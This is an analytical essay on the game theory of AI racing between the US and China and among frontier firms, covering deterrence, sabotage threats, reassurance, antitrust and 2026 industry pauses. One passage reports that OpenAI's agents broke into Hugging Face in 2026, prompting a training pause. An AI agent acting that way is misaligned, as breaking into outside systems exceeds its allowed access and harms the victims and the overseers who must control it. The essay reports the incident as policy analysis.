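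A high enough chance of disaster can make the agreement hold even if the cheat is certain to win. Setting w to 1 in the inequality gives d > 1 − 1/U, so the chance of disaster must exceed 33% when U is 1.5 and 90% when U is 10. A larger prize takes a higher chance of disaster to offset. Aarne and Petrie give this limit as 1/U, which doesn't follow from their inequality and would mean that a 10% chance of disaster is enough to deter a state that values winning at 10.

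### How bad losing is and how long it lasts

The inequality treats defeat as no better than a disaster. Aarne and Petrie accept that this is unrealistic, since a government would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by machines. If losing is worth L, the condition becomes

(1 − d)[wU + (1 − w)L] < 1.

In the starting case, raising L from 0 to 0.6 increases the value of cheating from 0.81 to 1.03, and the agreement fails. A government that dreads defeat has more reason to keep an agreement it trusts, because breaking it starts a race the government might lose. It also has more to fear from a rival that breaks the agreement first.

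Defeat may not be permanent either. Suppose the winner gets U and the loser gets 0 only while the winner's dominance lasts, and that both return to 1 afterwards. Let f be the share of the future's total value that falls within the period of dominance. Cheating is then worth

(1 − d)[1 + f(wU − 1)].

In the case with the larger prize, cheating is worth 1.08 if dominance is permanent (f = 1), so the agreement fails. If dominance covers only half the value of the future, cheating is worth 0.99 and the agreement holds. The agreement holds up to an f of 56%, which for a government with a δ of 0.90 a year means that the loser would recover within about 7.7 years. When wU is below 1, as in the starting case, the agreement holds however long dominance lasts.

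Winning is also worth less if the loser can still retaliate. If retaliation would reduce the winner's payoff by 0.4, U falls from 2 to 1.6 in the same case, and cheating is worth only 0.86.

### Whether an AI lead would be decisive

People who expect a decisive lead point mainly to AI's ability to speed up AI research. A country with more computing power can run more AI researchers, which find better methods and so produce better AI researchers. Aarne and Petrie think AI already speeds up this work. They add that capping the size of training runs would not stop the process, because a country could use its spare computing power for research instead. Dario Amodei warned in September 2026 that AI systems can help develop their successors and that progress might eventually outpace efforts to control it, according to Zee News' *Trump vs. Silicon Valley*.

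The most common reply to the winner-take-all view is that the leader isn't far enough ahead. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, estimates that the US leads China by two to three months, down from more than a year, despite strict export controls. It attributes the crowded field partly to developers copying each other's advances, and it argues that no single threshold in AI gives a decisive advantage, let alone a permanent one.

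The piece does not explain how it measured the gap. A short gap is also reassuring only if progress is slow. If AI capability doubles every year, a three-month lead makes the leader about 19% more capable. If AI research sped up until capability doubled every month, the same lead would make it eight times as capable. The small gap of 2026 is therefore good evidence that China can keep up at the present pace, but weaker evidence that it could keep up if AI systems took over most of the research.

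A leader would also have to turn better models into power over its rival. The Cipher Brief notes that the US military can take more than a year to certify a model and its supplier, so a three-month lead might disappear before soldiers could use it. Cyberattacks take less time because they don't require new factories or equipment. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* mentions that American researchers used AI in September 2026 to expose a flaw in WeChat, an app with more than 800 million users in China, but disabling a country's armed forces would be much harder than finding a flaw in a phone app.

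Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle. Suppose a rival has 600 warheads, roughly China's number in 2025, and an attacker has a 99% chance of disabling each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker can expect six warheads to survive, and the chance that none do is about 0.2%. The chances may not be independent, because an attack on the rival's command system might disable many warheads at once. But the attacker would still need to be extremely sure of success before risking several cities.

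Even a decisive lead might not be final. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Recovery could be easier with AI because a defeated country could keep the models it had downloaded. By The Cipher Brief's count, people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and built over 180,000 other models from them. The Cipher Brief also argues that most of the economic benefit goes to countries that spread AI through their industries, not to the one that builds the best model first. If so, the gap between winning and losing is smaller than the word "race" implies.

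A final victory therefore looks unlikely on present evidence, though a government might still race for it. If a government sees a 20% chance that victory would be final and worth 10, and values a victory that isn't final at 1.1, its average U is about 2.9, which would make cheating worth about 1.6 in the starting case. Doubt about finality protects an agreement only if the government thinks a final victory is very unlikely or wouldn't value dominating the world much more than security.

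### Promising not to use a victory

A rival's fear of defeat depends partly on what it thinks the winner would do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a decisive advantage. In the paper, "restraint" means sparing a defeated rival, so a country could practise it while developing AI as fast as possible. The aim is to keep a frightened rival from starting a war while it still can.

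Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States would get one, and whether the United States would use it to destroy the rival. An example (the numbers are not theirs) shows how these doubts can discourage a preventive attack. Suppose the rival counts its destruction as a loss of 100 and a preventive war as a loss of 30. It attacks if it puts the chance of destruction above 30%. If it is certain that the United States will get a decisive advantage, it holds back only if it puts the chance of aggressive use below 30%. But if it sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, the chance of destruction is at most 25%. The rival then has no reason to attack, even if it is certain that the United States would use the advantage to destroy it.

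A rival that is more certain that losing would be dangerous needs reassurance, which is difficult to provide. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 50 by using its advantage and lose 5 in reputation by breaking a public promise not to. It would make the promise, wait until it was dominant and then break it. Spending money in advance to show good faith doesn't help, because an aggressive government would spend it too. It has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid an early attack. In Patell and Guest's model, reassurance requires a penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its promise and is at least as large as the gain, which here is 50.

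Even a large penalty may no longer deter a country once the balance of power changes. A sum that matters to the United States today might be trivial if AI made the country far richer. A completely dominant country might also not need the cooperation that others would withdraw as punishment. Intentions can also change, because new officials take over and great power may change the people who hold it. A rival that correctly judged the current president to be peaceful would still have to worry about the next one.

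Patell and Guest suggest measures the United States could begin now. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how they want their AI systems to behave. Congress could demand to be consulted before any first strike and require fuller reports on secret weapons programmes that involve AI.

The War Powers Consultation Act, a 2014 bill that never passed, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. It might not have applied to an automated attack, which could involve no soldiers and end much sooner. New rules could also frighten a rival by suggesting that the United States expected to have weapons for such attacks soon.

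Patell and Guest's more speculative proposals would put something valuable at risk. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country that it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. A dominant United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would then have to strike the host and the rival at once. The chips, however many there were, might also be worth less to it than world domination.

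Another option is to make an attack technically impossible, perhaps with weapons that fire only after an enemy has attacked. Such weapons would have to resist both tampering by their owner and deception by the enemy. If the United States relied on AI systems that refused to help with an attack, rivals would also need to check that it had no hidden systems without this limit, and that the safe systems would not help build unsafe successors.

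Patell and Guest conclude that a rival is hard to reassure when it is sure that it will lose and that the winner means harm, but that reassurance is more feasible when the rival is uncertain. This seems right, although it means reassurance is weakest when a preventive war is most likely. Aarne and Petrie note the further difficulty that a leader would much prefer to promise not to attack, since it could then keep advancing. A laggard has reason to demand limits on the leader's capabilities instead, while it still has leverage.

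### Sabotage before the contest ends

A laggard that doesn't believe the leader's promises can still threaten sabotage, as in the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction described earlier. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), where sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks that spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centres.

The threat of sabotage has to be fairly reliable to deter a government that puts a high value on winning. If U is 3, d is 10% and w is 60%, cheating is worth 1.62. Suppose successful sabotage restores parity and takes a further 0.2 from the cheat, leaving it with 0.8. Cheating is then the worse choice only if sabotage succeeds at least 76% of the time.

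Critics doubt that a laggard could meet such a standard. Some think neither power could do enough damage without nuclear weapons. A leader that feared sabotage could also spread its training across many sites, hide some of them or put them underground. Even a successful attack might only delay the project, and the victim could rebuild with better defences. These objections are weaker if the laggard can repeat its attacks every few months, which might keep the contest open for years.

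A laggard that waits for clear proof that the leader is seeking dominance may be too late to stop it, but acting early risks mistaking an ordinary project for such a bid. Patell and Guest warn that a government might accept some risk of nuclear war to avoid what it saw as a threat to its existence. They also note wide disagreement about how likely a preventive conflict is, with Hendrycks and colleagues among those who consider it most likely.

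Aarne and Petrie describe a milder version of the same idea. Each bloc's AI chips would need regular permission from the other bloc to keep running, so either side could shut down much of the other's computing power without bombing anything. They don't expect governments to use this veto often. Its main purpose would be to give the laggard bargaining power. Both sides would have to install the system while they still trusted each other enough, and each would have to accept that its rival could switch off much of its AI industry.

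### What leaders say about winning

President Trump has repeatedly described AI as a contest with one winner. In a 14 September 2026 post quoted by Zee News, he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said the United States was ahead of China and everyone else. In another post, quoted in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, he called the idea that AI could take over the world or destroy humanity a hoax.

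Trump was less dismissive of safeguards on *60 Minutes* in November. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reports him saying that he didn't mind guardrails but would not accept "a deep second position" behind China. He also said that if the United States didn't have AI, China would, which would put America at "an unbelievable disadvantage" (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*). When the interviewer mentioned that some industry leaders see a 10% chance of AI destroying humanity, Trump answered that the risk was not as real as people say and that the government could manage it, according to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*.

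Some congressional Republicans have made similar arguments. CBS News quoted House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that rushed regulation would lose the race to China and threaten every American. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese.

If Trump means what he says, he values winning highly (U), sees little danger in racing (d) and thinks his side is likely to win (w). Each of these beliefs makes racing more attractive. If U is 3, d is 0 and w is 70%, for example, racing is worth 2.1, more than twice as much as an agreement.

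Chinese officials reject the idea of a race. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said in June that contest and rivalry should not dominate AI, according to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026). Xiao Qian, an AI governance scholar at Tsinghua University, told a Chinese newspaper in November that many American technology firms still see AI as winner-take-all, but that the competition is not zero-sum, according to 环球时报's *涉AI，特朗普最新表态* (2026). President Xi has warned about losing control of AI, and in Shenzhen he told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep it under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

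Despite these statements, Beijing did not welcome Amodei's call for a joint slowdown. Another foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that fear-mongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that Global Times, a state newspaper, claimed Amodei's real aim was to hold back China and preserve American dominance. Amodei had given some grounds for this suspicion by calling for democracies to keep as large a lead over autocracies as possible.

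China's position can be consistent even if its officials see little value in winning and some danger in racing. Aarne and Petrie's inequality assigns each side a payoff of 1 for cooperating, but a slowdown that froze today's positions might be worth 0.8 to the country that is behind. With a U of 2, a d of 10% and a 45% chance of winning, that country would get 0.81 from racing and narrowly prefer it. It might still accept an agreement that left it room to catch up.

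### Public words and private beliefs

These statements are weak evidence of what either government believes. Trump was answering critics of AI companies and opponents of new data centres, and invoking a race with a foreign rival helps him argue against both. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an opinion article in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, Edemilson Paraná similarly writes that talk of a race has become tied to American arguments for more investment and flexible regulation, citing OpenAI as an example. Chinese officials have a reason to sound cooperative because they want other countries to accept China's proposals for governing AI. Mint, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says that Beijing also sees AI as a way to strengthen its global power.

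Decisions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of what a government believes than speeches are. VOA reported that the United States has licensed some sales of Nvidia's advanced H200 chips to China. A government convinced that the winner would rule permanently would be very unlikely to let its only serious rival buy the means to win. But officials might have approved the sales because they thought the chips were too weak to matter, or because they wanted Chinese companies to depend on American suppliers. The tighter export rules of November fit a fear of losing better, though a government that wanted only an ordinary commercial or military advantage could also have imposed them.

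Officials and military experts may also be more candid when they write for each other. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 study by Xiao of how Chinese military researchers responded to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that mastered the board game Go. The military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. This suggests that Beijing could see a private company's breakthrough as a national threat, but it doesn't suggest that Beijing would expect the resulting lead to last.

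Most surveys about AI have not measured how much a cabinet values winning. For example, in a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, which Aarne and Petrie use to choose a value for d, the median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. An August 2026 survey by the news site Heatmap found that 75% of Americans opposed data centres in their communities. It would be more useful to ask officials in both countries how long they expect an AI lead to last, and how they think officials on the other side would answer.

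Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told CBS News that the American government thinks AI is risky, but that its main concern in dealing with China is technological competition. She believes Beijing sees the call for a slowdown as an American attempt to assert dominance. If she is right, each government's opinion of the other's motives may matter as much as its opinion of AI.

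### When each side takes the other for a believer

Two governments can race for a permanent lead even if neither believes one is possible. Suppose both are sceptics who think any lead would be temporary. Each values winning at 1.2 and losing at 0.6, and each thinks a race has a 10% chance of ending in disaster, which it values at 0. If only one races at first, it has a 60% chance of winning. A sceptic's payoffs are then as follows.

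| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Sceptic holds back** | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| **Sceptic races** | 0.86 | 0.81 |

A sceptic wants to match its rival's choice to hold back or race, so it should hold back if it is at least 28% sure that its rival will too. A believer who values a final victory at 3 will race whatever its rival does, even if it values losing at 0.

If each sceptic is 80% sure that the other is a believer, both race. Each gets 0.81 on average instead of 1, and each takes the other's decision to race as proof that it was right. Fear of a committed racer, described earlier, can produce the same result, but here even a small change in what each side thinks of the other might prevent it.

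Correcting one mistaken belief may not be enough. Suppose Beijing learns that Washington doesn't expect a permanent winner but thinks Beijing does. Beijing should then expect Washington to race out of fear, so it has reason to race too. A slogan meant for American voters could cause a similar problem. Even if Chinese officials dismissed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" as campaign talk, American officials might worry that Chinese officials had taken it seriously and were preparing to respond.

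The effect of these suspicions depends on how large a head start a secret racer could get. If the first side to race had a 60% chance of winning, a sceptic would have to be 28% sure that its rival would hold back in order to hold back itself. If that chance were 80%, the sceptic would have to be 85% sure, so even a modest suspicion that the other side believed in a final victory would be enough to start a race. Faster detection would allow two sceptics to hold back with much less certainty about each other's beliefs.

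## Rival firms inside rival states

RAND's model of the race assumes that each country sets priorities and its companies follow them. Abraham and colleagues deliberately leave out anything the firms might do for their own reasons. But in the United States, private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta train the leading models, and they compete with each other at least as directly as with Chinese developers. A government might promise restraint and fail to get its companies to comply. Companies might also want to slow down when their government does not, which is roughly what happened in September 2026.

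### How the threshold rises with the number of firms

Suppose n firms hold back and share a prize worth 1 in every round, so each gets 1/n. A firm that breaks the arrangement takes the whole prize for one round. The others then race too, and competition leaves every firm with nothing from then on. Holding back is worth (1/n)/(1 − δ) and the breach is worth 1, so a firm holds back when

(1/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

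If the others take k rounds to respond, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. The third column of the table shows the longest delay that still meets this condition when each firm has a δ of 0.9 a year. The last column shows the chance that every other firm holds back if each independently has a 90% chance of doing so.

| Number of firms | Threshold for δ | Slowest response that deters a breach | Chance that all the others hold back |
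|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 6.6 years | 90% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 3.8 years | 81% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 2.1 years | 66% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1 year | 39% |

If the shares are unequal, a firm's threshold is 1 minus its share. A company with 40% of the market needs a δ of 0.6, while one with 5% needs 0.95 if it could still win everything by racing. The company with the smallest share is therefore the hardest to keep in the arrangement, because it has the least to lose. These figures suit a winner-take-all contest better than today's market, where several companies would still make money after a race began.

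Reciprocity also works less well in groups. In *The Evolution of Reciprocity in Sizable Groups* (1988), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled players who cooperate only if enough of the others cooperated in the previous round. They found that such players can spread only under conditions that become extremely restrictive as the group grows.

A strict rule, under which a player cooperates only if everyone else did, is hard to exploit, but cooperation rarely starts under it. If one player in ten follows the rule, a player in a random pair has a 10% chance of meeting another follower. In a random group of ten, the chance that the other nine are all followers is about one in a billion. Cooperation starts more easily under a more tolerant rule, but a defector can profit while the others keep cooperating. AI companies don't meet at random, so free riding is probably a bigger problem for them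 than getting cooperation started.

In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004), Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler tested how the number of firms in a market affects collusion. Participants ran imaginary firms and chose how much to produce, and they could keep prices high by producing less. Some pairs of firms colluded. Groups of three usually produced about as much as the one-shot equilibrium predicts. Groups of four or five never colluded, and some were much more competitive than the equilibrium predicts.

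In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (2012), Miguel Fonseca and Normann compared markets of two, four, six and eight firms, with and without communication. Firms earned more when they could talk in markets of every size, and the gain was largest in the medium-sized ones. The few American companies at the frontier of AI may be in the range where tacit restraint usually fails and communication helps most.

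### An early model of a race among several developers

In their 2019 research agenda, *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts proposed a game in which each team chooses in every round whether to follow safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down. They listed the effect of adding teams as a question for later work. They also worried that an accidental lapse in safety could set off prolonged retaliation, and suggested studying apology and forgiveness as remedies.

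The race game described earlier developed from this work, and *Humans Are More Diverse* gives the rule for more than two firms. In each round the firms divide a benefit of 4 in proportion to their speed, which is 1 for a safe firm and 1.5 for an unsafe one. Precautions then subtract 1 from each safe firm's share. Two safe firms therefore gain 1 each per round, while five safe firms lose 0.2 each because their shares are only 0.8.

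The 100-point prize at the end makes the pressure worse. In a nine-round race, firms that are always safe finish with 59 points each if there are two of them and about 18 each if there are five. Even at the highest level of risk, a single unsafe choice against safe rivals raises a firm's average result to about 99 points with two firms, a gain of about two-thirds, and to about 90 with five, roughly five times what it would get by staying safe.

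That follows from the chosen numbers, which nobody has fitted to real companies. When language models played the game in groups of three to five, their unsafe choices did not rise steadily with group size.

### Playing at home and abroad

Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game. A government negotiating with a foreign government must also bargain with the legislators, companies and voters whose support it needs to carry out a deal. It may make a promise in good faith and then be unable to keep it, which Putnam called involuntary defection.

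George Tsebelis argued more generally in *Nested Games* (1990) that when people seem to act against their own interests, the observer may be watching only one of several games they are playing. A choice that makes no sense in that game can be the best one when all the games are considered together.

In the running example, suppose a government loses 1 point of domestic support each round it restrains its companies. Mutual restraint is then worth 2 to it instead of 3, and its grim-trigger threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If the loss is 2 points, no government that discounts the future at all will restrain its companies. A rival that sees only the international game would conclude that this government was impatient or hostile. If voters instead reward a government with 1 point for slowing AI down, the threshold falls to 0.25.

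Foreign observers also mistake what a company does for what its government wants. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Global Times treated the slowdown Amodei proposed as an American bid for dominance, even though Trump said no to it.

### When one firm breaks the limit

A mistake of this kind could do more damage if two countries had agreed to hold back. Suppose countries X and Y have five AI firms each, and all ten firms keep to a limit on training. Each firm gets 3 points a round while the limit holds and would get 1 in an open race. One firm in X then secretly trains a larger model and gets 5. Y's government notices the unusually large training run, assumes X's government approved it, and tells its own firms to race. X's government then does the same.

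At a δ of 0.9, the firm that cheated ends up with 14 points instead of 30. The other four firms in X, which kept to the limit, end up with 12.

A patient firm would not cheat under these terms. But a firm running out of money might have a δ of 0.4, which makes the breach worth 5.7 points and restraint only 5. Restraint between two countries can therefore depend on the least patient firm in either of them, however patient the governments are.

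More firms also mean more accidents and more secret breaches. If each of ten firms has an independent 5% chance of breaking the limit in a given round, at least one does so in 40% of rounds, and the first breach comes after about two and a half rounds on average.

Y's government does have a reason to hesitate, because with five firms in X, a single breach is weak evidence of what X's government intends. Suppose Y initially sees a 10% chance that X's government has secretly decided to race, and would be certain to see a breach if it had. If X's government is keeping its word, there is still a 23% chance that at least one of its five firms breaks the limit. After seeing a breach, Y should put the chance of a secret decision at 33%. If X had only one AI developer, that figure would be 69%.

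The response from X's government is more informative. Suppose a government that is keeping its word punishes the firm 90% of the time, and one that secretly wants to race does so 20% of the time. Y's suspicion then falls back to 10% if X punishes the firm and rises to 80% if X does nothing. Y would do better to wait for that response before letting its own firms race, provided the breach cannot decide the contest in the meantime.

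Penalizing only the guilty firm would also help. A government can refuse to sell chips or services to one foreign company, whereas ordering its own firms to race punishes everybody.

### What the companies did in 2026

No such agreement existed in 2026, but American companies held back in several ways. Their reasons varied, and only some of these cases count as reciprocity.

In February, Anthropic changed its position on pausing alone. It had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Its restraint is conditional on its own lead, not on whether its rivals have slowed down. Similarly, the leader in Roussel and colleagues' model can pause because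 it will probably win anyway.

In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They argued that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The statement was carefully worded, as Fortune (2026) notes. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the means of slowing progress, but did not commit any company to anything.

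The letter might have made each company a little more confident that the others would slow down if everyone did, but even that is uncertain because the signatories disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

OpenAI paused its training that summer after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to stop, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI would have had the same reason to pause if it had no competitors, so the pause is poor evidence of cooperation.

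The September call for a slowdown came closer to an opening move in a repeated game. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cited AI's growing role in its own development and the Hugging Face incident, warning that a more capable group of agents like those involved could do catastrophic damage. He divided his plan by how much each part depended on others. Anthropic would give outside evaluators employee-like access inside the company, whatever its rivals did. Joint limits on the rate of progress would require the other companies in democratic countries and some help from governments, and global coordination would require China's participation.

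International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that Altman called independent evaluators a great idea and replied that "we will do the same". Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the essay. The exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI is the best example of reciprocity in the year's events, because Anthropic committed itself without any guarantee and OpenAI, its closest rival, matched the commitment the same day.

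It was also a fairly easy commitment to make, because an evaluator does not slow down a training run, but it has proved harder to keep. In a December critique, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

Meta was more reluctant. Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Rivals cannot rely on a company to delay if it decides for itself when to do so. If Meta stayed out of a joint slowdown, the others would have to consider whether it could use the time to catch up.

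Meta joined the other leading companies in signing a White House accord on 29 September. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* describes it as a 308-word document that has no deadlines or enforcement and calls for less than several of the signatories had publicly demanded. The companies later agreed, at a meeting on 3 December, to hire an auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these measures limits how fast a company may train its models.

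### A delay that nobody else can see

The most direct restraint on training came at the end of November. Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had caused the delay. Amodei called six weeks substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

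The table separates the year's main episodes by their immediate cause.

| When | What happened | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|
| Early summer | Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 | Government restrictions |
| After the July attack | OpenAI paused training | Its own agents' behaviour |
| September | Anthropic promised access to outside evaluators | Its own decision, partly in response to OpenAI's incident |
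| September | OpenAI promised the same | Anthropic's promise |
| November | Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run | Its own decision, by its own account |

A company responded to a rival's restraint with its own in only one of these cases. By early December, no competitor seems to have announced a delay to match Anthropic's.

One reason may be that rivals cannot verify the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and nobody will see the day training starts. Anthropic had also disclosed the delay in October, listing it as a risk to investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing. The shares rose about 7% on the day the delay became news, though index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

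Tsebelis's argument also applies here. A firm can use a delay to compete for investors, recruits or favourable laws, as well as to encourage restraint in its competitors. The prospectus gives some reason to believe that Anthropic really moved the date, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

Another of Anthropic's commitments shows that a company may accept a stricter limit if its rivals must accept it too. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. It wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. If the two rules cover much the same work, Anthropic is willing to wait four to six times as long when its rivals have to wait as well.

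Amodei also relies on a gentler pressure than retaliation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Han and colleagues made a similar point in 2019, noting that a bad reputation could make it hard for a team to hire. Hiring pressure can spread practices that require little sacrifice and attract talented people, but it is less likely to persuade a company to give up a lead. thezvi adds that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in.

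### What competitors may agree on

American antitrust law makes it risky for these companies to turn tacit restraint into an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement whose only purpose is to limit output as illegal in itself, and a joint promise to slow development could look like one. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a safety motive probably wouldn't make such a deal legal. Companies would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research and each set its own timetable, because courts would weigh the benefits against the harm to competition.

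A company that pauses alone faces little legal risk, because it has made no agreement with its rivals. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, uses this distinction between pausing alone and pausing by agreement to assess a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would pause work on it and notify the other developers, which would pause work on similar models until someone had fixed the problem. The legal risk rises as the companies commit themselves more firmly in advance.

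The law therefore allows firms to show restraint without discussing it, which groups of four or five firms never managed in Huck and colleagues' markets. It discourages firms from talking to each other, although talking helped firms cooperate in Fonseca and Normann's markets. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust action may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. Congress could create an exemption, or enforcement agencies could announce that they will weigh the benefits of good-faith safety work before condemning it.

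Companies disagree about how much of an obstacle this is. Amodei wanted the government to consider an exemption. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, called an exemption unnecessary and said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been working together on safety for several weeks. He gave no details, so the companies may have been discussing tests and standards, which are legally easier to coordinate on than the speed of development.

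Regulators have reason to be cautious, because the formula at the start of this section is the textbook condition for a stable cartel. It applies whether the firms are protecting the public or their profits. Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, argued that strict safety rules could let the leading laboratories keep their lead by setting standards for everyone else. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes the same objection and adds that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture 1 billion dollars over five years to act as an evaluator. That payment also matters to rivals, because an evaluator's report can support reciprocity only if they believe it.

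### Developers outside the arrangement

Companies that hold back also have to consider developers that never agreed to do the same. Many Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Once people have copied such a model, its developer cannot withdraw it, even under a later agreement to pause.

If five firms hold back and outsiders take 30% of the prize as a result, each of the five gets 0.14 a round instead of 0.2. If any of them could still win the whole prize by racing, the threshold for δ rises from 0.80 to 0.86. It stays at 0.80 if the outsiders would keep their 30% whatever the five did, because a defector could then win only the remaining 70%. Outsiders therefore weaken restraint through the share they gain because the five have slowed down.

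Open weights increase the number of developers that an agreement has to cover. They also reduce what any of those developers can win by breaking it, because downloaded models help a loser recover.

Outsiders can also learn from the leaders' closed models through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun sharing information about rivals that do this, according to City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*. These three competitors evidently can cooperate when it protects each firm's own revenue, which is much easier than agreeing to give up revenue.

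### Whether governments can bind their firms

A law that sets one limit for every company would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves. It would also cover companies that prefer not to cooperate, which is why Amodei considers regulation the most effective way to slow the frontier. If both the United States and China had such laws and enforced them, the ten firms in the example would act as two players, and the threshold for δ would fall from 0.9 to 0.5.

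The US government showed in 2026 that it can act quickly against its own companies. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI split the release of GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers. But these measures restricted who could use a finished model. A company can keep training during a suspension and, if the order allows, use the suspended model in its own research. China likewise requires companies to register generative AI services before offering them to the public, which gives officials more control over release than over training.

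The American bills under discussion also focus on testing. InfoCom describes the FRONTIER Act, which would make developers submit new models to independent evaluators, and a bipartisan Senate proposal to let the commerce secretary test models before release. Amodei's principles for legislation go further and include speed limits on AI that improves itself.

A foreign government would have trouble checking a speed limit of that kind. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares it with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned the nuclear tests that other countries could detect from a distance but not underground tests. A training run inside a known data centre is more like an underground test.

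Even an imperfect law would reduce accidental conflict. If domestic inspectors stopped four out of five breaches in the earlier example, each firm's chance of breaking the limit would fall from 5% to 1% a round, and at least one of the ten firms would break it in about 10% of rounds instead of 40%. However, the remaining breaches would look more suspicious, because they would be rare under an honest government with good inspectors. After a breach, Country Y would put the chance that X's government had secretly chosen to race at 69%, up from 33%.

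A government strong enough to restrain its firms can also push them to go faster. In September 2026 the heads of several leading companies said they wanted to slow down, and Trump refused, saying China would get ahead. Having two governments decide instead of ten players makes restraint easier only if both governments want it, and here the companies seemed more willing than either government.
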